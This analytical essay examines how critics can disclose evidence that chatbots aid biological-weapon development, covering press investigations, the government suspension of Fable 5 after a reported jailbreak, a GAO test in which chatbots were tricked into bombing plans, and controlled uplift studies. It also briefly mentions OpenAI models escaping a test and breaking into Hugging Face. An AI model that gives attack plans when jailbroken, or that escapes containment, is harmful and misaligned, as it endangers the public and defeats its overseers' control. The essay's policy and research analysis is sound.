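Suppose a campaign group with three employees ran the forty-person experiment and wants to follow this procedure. It could easily publish the log. Completing the form would be harder, because the first part requires a threat model and the group would need a biosecurity expert to write one. The completed form would be dangerous, so the group would have to keep it secure. Signing in public should make the reviewers more careful, but the developer's lawyers and any potential thief would also learn who has seen the material.

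Navaie also sets stricter requirements when more depends on a claim. Researchers whose claims will be used to justify releasing a model or deciding how to govern it need a formal body like a university ethics board, with standing members and written minutes. A campaign group that wants a regulator to suspend a chatbot is making that kind of claim, so it would face the strictest version of the procedure. It might persuade a university to let it use an ethics board, but these boards mainly exist to protect research participants, and their members may know little about weapons.

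A three-person committee is also less reliable than it looks, because its decision can depend on who is picked. The bird-flu board split 12 to 6 after its members had read the same papers and heard the same secret briefing. Three of those 18 people, picked at random and voting by majority, would have about a 25% chance of reversing the board's decision. If any one of the three could veto publication, they would have about a 73% chance of blocking it. Navaie sets no voting rule, so a small critic should choose one before anyone reads the material, and should add two or three more reviewers if it can find them.

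Developers could also wear down a small group by challenging one decision after another, since each challenge would require new reviewers. The procedure would help critics more if developers had to follow it themselves. A critic could then see what kinds of evidence a company had withheld, who approved withholding it and when the company had to reconsider, and could demand a second committee. But no rule requires developers to follow the procedure, and nobody has shown that it works in practice. Navaie tested the paper's scoring system on eight existing studies without convening a committee.

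A small critic can still use the parts that take fewer resources. It could fill in the form with one independent biosecurity expert, and it could publish a log entry that gives a reason and a review date. That date would put less pressure on a developer than a software disclosure deadline, because the critic promises only to reconsider and may keep the material secret.

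## What withholding detail does to public pressure

If a critic removes everything dangerous from a report, the developer may no longer need to answer it. Several scientists faced this problem in the spring of 2026. They had gotten chatbots to give alarming answers about biological weapons, and they wanted newspaper readers to know about the answers without being able to use them.

### The New York Times transcripts

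The New York Times published its investigation on April 29, 2026. *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*, a reprint in the Malaysian newspaper The Star, describes more than a dozen conversations that scientists had shared with the Times. Some of the scientists belonged to a small group of experts that AI companies hire to look for catastrophic risks in their products.

A developer hired David Relman, a Stanford University microbiologist who has advised the US government on biological threats, to test a chatbot before its release. One evening in the summer of 2025, the chatbot gave him a plan for a mass-casualty attack, including answers to questions he had not thought to ask. Relman asked the Times not to print the name of the pathogen or other specifics because he feared inspiring an attack. He also declined to name the company because he had signed a confidentiality agreement.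 He said the company added some safeguards after his tests, but he thought they were insufficient.

Leaving out the company's name hurt readers far more than leaving out the pathogen, which mattered little to them. Without the name, reporters could not ask the company why it had settled for safeguards that its own tester found too weak, and a legislator who wanted to hold a hearing would not have known whom to call. The name might have helped an attacker, since Relman thought the danger remained. But confidentiality agreements can outlast the danger, as the bounty NDAs do.

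Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, did name the products. He shared chats from OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude about spreading biological material, threats to farming and a new toxin, but withheld others he considered too dangerous. A Google research tool had given another scientist, who stayed anonymous for fear of professional reprisals, 8,000 words of instructions for making a virus. He said they contained errors but could still have helped a malicious person significantly. The scientists worried that news articles might give attackers a road map, but they hoped public scrutiny would push companies to make their products safer.

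All three companies replied that the chats shared with the Times did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Google said its biologists had judged that Esvelt's chats with an older Gemini model were harmless and based on public information. OpenAI said one of his examples did not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm". Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said there was an enormous difference between plausible-sounding text and what a person would need to act.

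The Times had also shown the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University called some of the chatbots' strategies for spreading infection "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan. Gustavo Palacios, a virus expert at Mount Sinai in New York, doubted that an amateur could make a virus by following instructions, but he worried about experienced people using AI. These experts were more concerned than the developers, but Times readers saw only a few sentences from each chat, so they could not tell who was right.

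### Why critics publish their mildest examples

The developers' reply may well have been accurate. Critics withhold whatever could do harm, so they publish only their mildest examples. A company can then truthfully call those examples mild, and critics cannot answer without releasing worse ones.

Suppose two critics have each collected a dozen transcripts from the same chatbot. One has four that would seriously help an attacker, while the other has nothing worse than textbook biology. Both publish three harmless excerpts and say they are holding back the rest for safety, so their reports look the same. A reader who thought there was a 30% chance that a critic had dangerous transcripts has no reason to change that estimate after reading the excerpts, because either critic would have published them.

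The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that a seller with good evidence about a product will usually reveal it, so a buyer should assume the worst of a seller who stays silent. Readers who apply this rule to a critic will assume the published examples are the strongest the critic has. The rule fails here because a critic may withhold the strongest evidence to avoid causing harm, though a critic who is bluffing can give the same reason.

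Withholding examples makes it easier for the developer to avoid public pressure. The developer can often look up the withheld conversations, since they took place on its servers, but it has no duty to mention them. It can comment only on the published examples without saying anything false. The Frontier Model Forum's advice to publish less about worse results adds to the problem.

Legislators face the same difficulty as newspaper readers. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, presents the warnings about misuse alongside a June 2026 interview in which the Nobel laureate Jennifer Doudna said she was not seeing chatbots produce brand-new ideas in biology. A member who reads both has no transcript to check the two expert opinions against.

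Mild examples can still embarrass a developer if they show it failing to follow its own rules. In one of Esvelt's chats, ChatGPT refused a request on the grounds that the answer would be too easy to misuse, then carried out a harmless version of the same task. Readers could see that the refusal had failed without knowing biology. OpenAI could say the answer was harmless, but it could not easily claim that the chatbot had behaved as intended. The tobacco papers had a similar effect when they contradicted what executives had told Congress under oath.

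### What changed after the article

Google said its newest models would no longer answer the "more serious" of the questions, including the request for virus instructions. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that none of the chats could cause harm, although a company may block harmless answers as a precaution, as Anthropic says it does. According to Esvelt, Anthropic adjusted Claude's filters so that it would refuse to discuss one threat to agriculture. The Times found that the change left a gap, and Sanderford said this was deliberate because the company considered the remaining risk lower. The companies had made these changes by the time the article appeared, so they were prompted by the scientists' warnings, the reporter's questions or work already under way.

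In early June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft's AI division signed an open letter to Congress. The Deep Dive's *The CEOs Behind ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Just Warned Congress* quotes its warning that the lack of knowledge that has kept biological weapons from "bad actors" may "meaningfully erode". Esvelt signed too. The signatories asked for a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their orders, as some already do voluntarily, and to keep records for investigators. Fortune (2026) cited the Times investigation when reporting on the letter, but proposals for compulsory screening are much older than the article. Screening could stop an attacker regardless of which chatbot they had used. The law would also put new legal duties on DNA companies but not on the developers whose chatbots the Times had described.

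Legislators found it easier to challenge developers about harms with identifiable victims. On June 4, members of Congress wrote to OpenAI and Google DeepMind about reports linking their chatbots to shootings and suicides (Office of Representative Foushee, 2026). Families who have sued over suicides have put chat logs in court filings, where anyone can read them. An attack that has not happened has no victims to speak about it, and nobody should publish a chat log that explains how to carry it out.

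Critics can also safely publish comparisons between companies, which show customers and reporters which ones to question. The Times mentioned a new report in which Google's latest model was worse than other leading chatbots at refusing high-risk questions about biology. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades developers, gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment in the summer of 2026, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D-.

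In November the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, published a test of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) reports that the agency's staff got detailed plans for bombings and attacks on the power grid in less than half a day. The product names and the time taken were enough to make the story damaging without the plans themselves. But readers have more reason to trust an official watchdog with no stake in the result than a campaign group making the same claim.

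### The Wall Street Journal and the insiders

The Wall Street Journal avoided part of the problem by reporting on what a company knew. According to its investigation, published on July 25, 2026, hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons, and some got usable answers. The sources included current and former employees of OpenAI and other developers, as well as policy advisers and weapons researchers.

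The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* summarises the most damaging parts. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI internally rated GPT-5 as high-risk because it could help people with little education create biological hazards. Staff kept finding dangerous answers after the release, including step-by-step guides that they thought a high school biology student could follow. The company still lowered the risk rating that autumn. Executives also reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, because refusals might hinder health researchers.

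These details help the public judge the company without helping an attacker much. Readers don't need to know virology to ask why OpenAI lowered the rating while its staff were still finding problems. The company was also less able to dismiss the answers as mild. Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, writes that biology and terrorism experts had reviewed the exchanges and judged some of them "deadly accurate".

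OpenAI said that most of the questions concerned poisons, that it designs its models to refuse harmful requests, and that it can identify and disrupt attempts to get harmful biological information. It had banned the users but had not told the authorities, which it was not legally required to do. It said it does refer people to the police when it thinks there is a credible danger. Much of the later discussion was about the decision not to tell the authorities. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) presented the main issue as whether the company should have notified law enforcement. People can debate that question without seeing any of the chatbot's answers.

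Pearl, writing for the technology site Gizmodo, was not persuaded by the Journal's method and thought that for now reliable books were probably more dangerous than chatbots. The answers stayed secret, so readers had to trust unnamed people who had seen them. Outside critics also cannot produce this kind of evidence alone. They need employees who are willing to risk their careers, as Merrell Williams did when he copied the tobacco papers, and those employees choose what to reveal and when.

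Developers can publish similar information themselves. In September, Anthropic reported five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that might have supported weapons. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, notes that the company blocked the chats though no law required it to. Such reports give the public facts it would otherwise lack, but the company chooses which cases to include.

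### Worst-case accidents at chemical plants

American campaigners against dangerous chemical plants faced a similar limit in the 1990s, but they had one advantage over AI critics because the law made companies write down the evidence. After a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to collect accident plans from sites that hold large amounts of hazardous chemicals. About 15,000 sites had to file by June 1999.

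Each plan included a worst-case scenario. For a toxic gas, the company assumed that its largest tank emptied in ten minutes in unfavourable weather. It calculated how far the gas could drift before it became too thin to do serious harm, drew a circle of that radius around the plant and counted the residents inside. The count is higher than the number of people a single accident would probably harm, because wind would carry the gas in one direction and it would miss most of the circle.

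The EPA meant to post all the plans online. The Federal Bureau of Investigation and the chemical industry objected that a searchable list would show terrorists which plants endangered the most people. Campaigners wanted the list so that they could concentrate on those same plants. Unlike a chatbot's test score, the number of people at risk could itself help an attacker choose a target.

The agency dropped its plan in 1998, but anyone could still have requested the data under the Freedom of Information Act and posted them. Congress blocked this in August 1999 with the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act. Officials could be fined for releasing the worst-case data outside the permitted channels. Most companies had to hold a public meeting to explain their plans to neighbours. Under rules issued in 2000, the government opened at least 50 reading rooms, where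 visitors must show identification and may take notes but not make copies. Each month, a visitor can read the worst cases for up to ten plants anywhere in the country, plus those for any plant that could affect their home or workplace.

These rules let residents find out about a nearby plant but make it very hard to assemble a national list. At ten plants a month, one person would need 125 years to read all 15,000 plans. A well-organised group could divide the work, but it would need many volunteers to copy figures by hand.

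Campaigners still published a good deal, including totals that reporters and legislators could quote. OMB Watch, an open-government campaign group, posted companies' own summaries of their plans. In 2006 the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group, reported that 284 sites had switched to safer chemicals or processes, or moved, which removed the threat of a major toxic gas cloud for at least 30 million people. Two years later it counted 80 million people living within range of a worst-case release from one of 101 especially dangerous plants.

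It is hard to say how much the secrecy slowed reform. Congress never passed a general requirement for plants to switch to safer chemicals, but the industry's opposition might have prevented that even without the secrecy. Fear of terrorism, which was the argument for secrecy, also persuaded some managers to act. Soon after September 11, 2001, the Blue Plains sewage works in Washington, DC, replaced its chlorine gas with a safer disinfectant.

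The dispute has continued over information that the 1999 law never restricted. In 2024 the EPA opened an online search tool for the less sensitive parts of the plans, such as the chemicals a site holds and its past accidents. It took the tool down in April 2025, after industry groups complained about security. The Data Liberation Project, which obtains and publishes government records, had already posted a copy of the database without the worst-case scenarios, which remain in the reading rooms.

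A chemical company could not easily dismiss a campaigner's figure as mild or invented, because the figure came from the company's own filing. Researchers who test chatbots have no comparable document. If the law required developers to file a worst-case assessment with a regulator, critics could cite it, and residents, or at least their representatives, could check it in a supervised room.

### A box of test tubes at the White House

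Esvelt had already tried showing dangerous evidence only to officials. In 2023 he asked ChatGPT to help him assemble a pathogen that could cause mass death, and it gave him accurate instructions, including which materials to buy. Dance writes in *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* that Esvelt put the unassembled pieces in test tubes and packed them in a box. His colleague Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, took the box to a White House meeting on biological risks.

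The box of tubes let Esvelt show the officials what the chatbot had helped him obtain, so he did not have to choose between a harmless excerpt and a public recipe. The officials could also ask a government scientist to look at the contents. The demonstration showed that the chatbot had done more than produce plausible text, though it did not prove that a novice could have assembled what was in the tubes.

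That October President Biden signed the executive order on AI that President Trump later revoked. One provision directed agencies to make screening by DNA suppliers a condition of federal research funding. Officials were hearing similar warnings from many people, so the box was only partly responsible. When Times reporters tried a common jailbreak in 2026, ChatGPT discussed details of the virus Esvelt had chosen for the demonstration. Most voters had never heard of the box, so few could ask why the problem remained.

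### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The best evidence that private warnings work comes from June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 off the market three days after its June 9 launch. Claude Mythos 5 was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Fable 5 was a general-use version of it with added safeguards to stop people from using it for cyberattacks.

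Researchers at Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a jailbreak and told the company. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. The officials suggested that he tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day, June 11. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) says at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

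On the afternoon of June 12, the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down. A letter then imposed export controls, which restrict what a company may supply to foreigners. The controls also applied to foreign nationals living in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

The public knew very little about the reasons for the directive. Anthropic had said at the launch that it was probably impossible to make any model immune to jailbreaks, but the Amazon report was private. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specifics and officials had given the company only verbal evidence. Jassy's role became public through unnamed sources, including a Reuters source cited in Arab News' *Amazon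 voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026). Most of what people learned about the jailbreak came from Anthropic, which had the most to gain from playing it down.

By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak gave access only to routine defensive security work. In one case the model also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, but the company found that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could do the same. Katie Moussouris, the bug bounty pioneer, had been shown the report by Anthropic and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. A source familiar with the government's thinking replied that the company had been overconfident and could have avoided the suspension by fixing the problem or pausing access.

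The suspension ended after nearly three weeks. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says a new filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models for testing, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks and staff for joint research. These were larger concessions than any that critics had won by going to the newspapers.

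But the people who raised the alarm had unusual advantages. Jassy runs one of the world's largest companies and was already on the phone to the White House. The administration also distrusted Anthropic before he called, because the company had fought the Pentagon over military uses of its models and had allowed more organisations to use Mythos than officials liked. The National Security Agency was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Rich Barton-Cooper's warning to SpaceXAI got only an automated reply, whereas Amazon's finding, which Anthropic judged minor, led to a shutdown within about a day. Governments evidently act on private warnings, but their response may depend as much on who gives the warning as on how serious it is.

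### When officials are the only audience

Officials have advantages as an audience. They can hold classified material, order a company to act, and ask weapons experts whether a model's answer would work. The Fable 5 case also suggests that a government can get a developer to make changes much faster than newspaper readers can.

But withholding detail prevents outsiders from judging whether the officials decided well. Critics of Nissen and Wolski could reanalyse the rosiglitazone data and show how uncertain the result was. Outside researchers could not do the same with the Amazon report, though it led to the withdrawal of a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. The government may have disrupted the work of Anthropic's customers over something other chatbots could do, as Anthropic claimed, or it may have responded to a danger whose seriousness the public never learned.

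Even members of Congress had to write letters. On August 3, the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026) sent six senior officials a letter on behalf of five Democratic senators. The senators called the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable", CyberScoop reported. In their view, the administration had overstepped with Fable 5 but had been too passive in July, when OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

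Legislators cannot follow up a private warning they never hear about. Because the Hugging Face break-in was public knowledge, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, could open an investigation and send OpenAI 16 questions. Two outside research groups had already examined the incident, but their investigation was incomplete and limited in scope. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes Hawley as writing that the American people "deserve to know the details".

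A private warning also loses its effect when the people who heard it leave their jobs. Several senior biosecurity experts left the executive branch in 2025, including the leading scientist on the National Security Council, and the Times reported in April 2026 that nobody had replaced them. Federal budget requests for biodefence had fallen by nearly half. The White House said that some staff on the council and at other agencies still worked on biosecurity. Anyone can still look up the tobacco papers, but any successors to these experts would have to know about the 2023 demonstration to act on it.

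Secret evidence also gives officials power over the companies they oversee. One person told Axios that the Fable 5 affair had created a "de-facto licensing regime" in which companies would not dare to cross the White House. An administration could use an undisclosed finding to punish a developer it dislikes, or ignore one about a developer it favours, and voters would have no way to know. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". Such a law could require officials to publish how serious they judged a flaw to be, when they told the developer and how long the repair took, while keeping the jailbreak secret.

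## What withholding detail does to verification

Officials heard the secret evidence in the Fable 5 affair, but David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, met experts who would not take theirs to officials. On his blog, Reflective Altruism, Thorstad argues that biological threats to humanity's survival may be smaller than many effective altruists suppose. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and some of its members specialise in preventing man-made pandemics. Thorstad asked senior people in the movement, including biosecurity specialists, what the danger was, and they replied that the details were an information hazard. He suggested that they take their concerns to a leading government health agency or the CIA for independent evaluation, and they refused. One said they understood why he could not believe them without a detailed argument,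 and that they could live with that.

An outside critic who wants a regulator to act needs to be believed, whereas a specialist who only wants to do research can perhaps manage without that.

For *Propaganda or Science* (2023), the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn looked up every source on biological risk in a policy paper that argued that some future AI models would be too dangerous to release openly. 1a3orn judged that none of the sources gave good evidence for this. Some were Anthropic's statements about data that nobody outside the company could see. Anthropic had reported, for example, that biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours testing its models, and that an unrestricted model could speed up an attacker who otherwise had only the internet. 1a3orn wanted to know whether the experts had also spent 150 hours looking for the same information online. The rest of the evidence led back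 to a single classroom exercise, which had no control group working without a chatbot.

1a3orn set two conditions for believing that chatbots make biological weapons easier to build. A chatbot must provide information that people could not easily get from the internet or a textbook, and a lack of information must be a large part of what stops attackers. If 99.9% of the difficulty lies elsewhere, such as in obtaining materials, even a perfect chatbot can remove only the other 0.1%. A critic can check the first condition by comparing a chatbot with a search engine, without revealing anything dangerous. The second is much harder to address safely, because an explanation of what stops attackers is a threat model.

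In the discussion under the post, one participant argued that an organisation seeking laws on the strength of secret information must be "absolutely above reproach" in its reasoning, evidence, funding and bias. The participant said it should explain what results would prove it wrong, and pay trusted people who disagree with it to work with it on the question. Someone else objected that democracies often base security laws on secrets, such as what intelligence agencies know about spying. Another reader responded by citing Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction. That example shows how far a government can go on a secret claim before anybody outside can check it, though it doesn't show that such claims are usually false.

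An employee of SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, defended the specialists, arguing that experts on biological risk often hold evidence they think would be dangerous to share, so some of their reasons will be missing from anything they publish. A careful expert would withhold the details of a real danger, so withholding them is poor evidence of a bluff. But the employee conceded that an expert can misread a secret example, and secrecy makes such a mistake hard to catch. Something similar happened when a research group kept the genetic sequence of a bacterial toxin out of public databases.

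This defence explains why an expert would refuse a philosopher, but it is less convincing as a reason to refuse a government agency that already guards weapons secrets. A specialist might reasonably distrust such an agency, since agencies leak and governments have run their own biological weapons programmes. But that distrust would be a reason to look for a different evaluator, and Thorstad's contacts apparently did not offer one.

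Withholding detail also hinders specialists. *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?* describes how hard it is to decide how to divide money between biological risk and AI risk when even estimating the chance of a biological catastrophe may require hazardous discussion.

### What a bare claim is worth

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much less a reader should believe a critic who withholds the evidence. Suppose there are 1,000 suspected dangers in chatbots, of which 100 are real. Without further information, a reader should give each suspicion a 10% chance of being right. Now suppose that critics find convincing, checkable evidence for 80 of the 100 real dangers and, through bad luck or bad method, for 45 of the 900 imaginary ones. A reader who sees such evidence should raise the chance to 64%, because 80 of the 125 dangers with evidence are real.

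Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, gives the same answer. It multiplies the odds before the evidence by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often such evidence turns up when a claim is true than when it is false. Here the ratio is 80% divided by 5%, or 16. A 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9, and multiplying by 16 gives odds of 16 to 9, or a 64% chance.

A critic who asserts a danger but withholds the evidence gives readers much less reason to believe it. Sincere experts make mistakes and some people exaggerate, so suppose critics would make such a claim for 80% of real dangers and 40% of imaginary ones. The likelihood ratio is then only 2, and the claim raises the probability that the danger is real from 10% to 18%. That may justify a small step, such as another test, but few legislators would take a popular product off the market on that basis.

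Suppose the critic then shows everything in private to an independent panel, much as the Times showed its transcripts to seven experts. The panel endorses 90% of the real dangers it sees and 15% of the imaginary ones, so its endorsement multiplies the odds that the danger is real by 6. They rise from 2 to 9 to 12 to 9, which is a 57% chance. The public can then believe the claim almost as firmly as if it had seen the evidence itself.

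This depends on the panel not sharing the critic's mistakes. If its members came from the critic's own circle and endorsed 45% of the imaginary dangers, they would be only twice as likely to endorse a real danger as an imaginary one, and their endorsement would raise the chance that the danger is real to only 31%. If an independent panel declined to endorse the claim, that chance would fall below 3%. Critics therefore have a reason to avoid an independent panel if their evidence is weak, but should want one if it is strong. By this reasoning, Thorstad's contacts damaged their case more by refusing the CIA than by refusing him.

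### The classroom exercise

Much of the detail readers need to check evidence is harmless to publish, but the exercise that 1a3orn criticised left some of it out. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes a class at MIT designed by Kevin Esvelt, who also prepared the box of test tubes for the White House. "Dual-use" means the same biology can help or harm.

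Students and instructors without graduate training in science formed three groups of three or four. Each group had one computer with access to several chatbots, and one hour to get them to help plan a pandemic. The groups reported that the chatbots had suggested pathogens and explained how someone might obtain them, mostly without refusing. Soice and colleagues concluded that chatbots would make pandemic agents widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training, as soon as scientists credibly identified such agents.

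The exercise had no control group that spent the same hour with only a search engine. The students could also search the web on their own devices, so even within the groups, the chatbots' contribution can't be separated from that of the web. They had also already heard experts discuss deliberate pandemics. The exercise showed that chatbots would answer dangerous questions, but not that the answers helped anyone more than a search engine would have. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, lists the exercise as giving no controlled estimate of uplift.

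Soice and colleagues revealed more than they needed to, and their evidence was weaker than it could have been for reasons other than secrecy. They named the pathogens, reasoning that the ones an amateur might be able to obtain were unlikely to cause a pandemic even if someone released them on purpose. But they did not have detailed records of the conversations, so even a vetted expert could not have checked them. A comparison group would have strengthened the evidence without giving attackers any information.

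In fairness, they called it a qualitative classroom exercise and published it as a warning. One of their requests, that outside experts test large models before release, was reasonable even though the evidence was weak. Researchers behind a later study that also lacked a comparison group accepted that their study did not show that existing open models significantly increased the risk from non-experts. Critics had noticed the missing comparison group without seeing any of the hazardous answers.

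### Comparison groups at a computer

Later studies added the missing group. In a 2024 exercise listed in the same comparison of tests, 15 red teams worked with either a chatbot and the web or the web alone. The two groups' results did not differ significantly (p = 0.64, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 64% of the time). The researchers did not name the chatbots, so readers could not tell which products the reassuring result applied to.

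Zhang and colleagues, several of whom work at SecureBio, tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems. Ten had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, and they answered written questions over two months, alternating between chatbots and the internet alone. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and most did one coding task, with or without chatbots. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

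Readers can use the published numbers to interpret the reported fourfold gain. The exact figure, 4.16, is an odds ratio, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is closer to a 3.5-fold gain. On a test of practical virology, novices scored 27.7% with chatbots and 5.1% without. Experts using only the internet scored 22.2%, though they had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. About 90% of participants with chatbots reported no difficulty with the safeguards.

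Readers can find the weak points too. Only ten people produced the results on six of the eight question sets. Participants knew whether they had a chatbot, which may have affected how hard they tried. Chatbots gave no advantage on one set of problems, where participants scored 53.4% with them and 58.2% without. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they had given everyone the key scientific paper, though they had also accidentally left out part of the instructions. If they are right about the paper, much of a chatbot's value on that set would have been in finding the right source.

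Zhang and colleagues left out operational detail and published aggregate results. They acknowledge that their paper creates an attention hazard, because it shows people with little training that a chatbot can bring them to the level of an expert. They argue that hiding the finding would have held back better safeguards. Two of the question sets are public, but outsiders have to trust that the private ones test something an attacker would need.

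A newer trial shows how much a sceptical reader can learn from harmless details. In November 2026, the AI developer Reflection released its *Beam Model Technical Report*, which describes 20 novices who planned how to recreate a dangerous virus. The trial tested whether the company's new model, Beam, helped them more than the Chinese model Kimi K3 did. The difference was not statistically significant, and one unusual result had a large influence. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help.

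That does not follow, because a comparison between two chatbots cannot show whether either is better than a search engine, and 20 people are too few to rule out a large effect. A reader can see this without knowing which virus was used. But Reflection also says that it chose the virus and the type of attacker to give the most convincing evidence to the broadest set of people, and a reader cannot judge that claim without knowing the virus's name.

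### Comparison groups in a laboratory

A good plan does little for someone who cannot carry it out. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues asked ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin, which takes about three days. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet.

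On the first attempt, three people in the chatbot group and one in the other group finished. If the chatbot made no difference, at least three of the four successes would still fall in its group by chance about 26% of the time, so this is weak evidence of uplift. Staff also gave hints to people who got stuck. After a second attempt, the chatbot group had four successes. The paper reports a total of three for the other group, but the attempts it describes add up to two.

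An outsider can catch that discrepancy because the task was harmless and Romero-Severson and colleagues could publish everything, including the materials, the equipment and the number of people who passed each day. Another laboratory could repeat the whole study.

Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a much larger trial in the summer of 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). It gave 153 people with little laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use chatbots as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The chatbots came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and had their safety filters switched off. Participants worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. These ranged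 from measuring small amounts of liquid to producing a harmless virus.

Only four people in the chatbot group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The chatbot group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. The difference closest to significance was in growing cells, which 68.8% of the chatbot group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded at. Among those who attended nearly every session, the difference on that task was significant (79.7% against 62.5%).

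Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after the trial. It estimated that chatbots make success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The low end would mean that chatbots make success less likely. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the chatbot group to finish the core tasks. So few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that chatbots make no difference, and readers can work this out because the paper gives the counts.

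The trial had other safeguards against bias that did not weaken security. Active Site registered its main outcome in advance. An independent statistician assigned people to groups using random numbers that a US government agency publishes, so nobody could secretly put the most able people in one group. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a chatbot. Before publication, an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the risks and approved the paper. One board member represented the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' consortium that had helped fund the trial.

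| Study | What outsiders can check | What they have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Soice and colleagues | The set-up of the exercise, including the missing comparison | What the chatbots answered, and how the students got those answers |
| Zhang and colleagues | Scores by group, and the questions in two public sets | Whether the private questions test skills that matter to an attacker |
| Reflection | The number of people and the choice of comparison | Whether the unnamed virus was a fair choice |
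| Romero-Severson and colleagues | The full procedure and the results for each day | How much the hints helped |
| Hong and colleagues | The tasks, the pass marks, the counts and the statistical methods | Whether doing well at these tasks predicts doing well at dangerous ones |

Chatbots from the same period helped novices a great deal with tasks on a screen and perhaps a little with work at a laboratory bench. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, draws the same contrast. Hong and colleagues' records suggest that the difference may arise because the chatbots often gave wrong answers when participants had to choose pieces of DNA and chemicals, and a novice may not know enough to notice. People in both groups said that YouTube had helped them most. But both trials used models from 2025, and today's models are much stronger, so neither result reliably shows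 how much a chatbot can help a novice now.

### What harmless tasks leave out

Both laboratory studies used harmless proxy tasks, so the researchers could publish their methods and avoid some of the legal risks that the *International AI Safety Report* describes. But readers have to infer the dangerous conclusion from the harmless result themselves.

Active Site's trial was easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants worked in a fully stocked laboratory, so they did not have to buy materials or set one up, and they did the steps as separate exercises, some of them simpler than the real thing. The trial was harder in other ways, because participants could work only four hours a day and could not study at home or ask anyone for help. A determined attacker might work longer days, study at home and get help for a year. The published results do not show which of these differences matter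 more.

Suppose a dangerous project has five independent steps, a novice has a 30% chance of managing each, and a chatbot multiplies each chance by 1.4, to 42%. The chance of finishing rises from 0.24% to 1.3%, more than fivefold. If the project also has a sixth step that one novice in a hundred can manage, with or without a chatbot, the chatbot still makes success more than five times as likely, but only about one novice in 7,700 finishes with its help. If no novice can do the sixth step, the chatbot doesn't change the chance of finishing.

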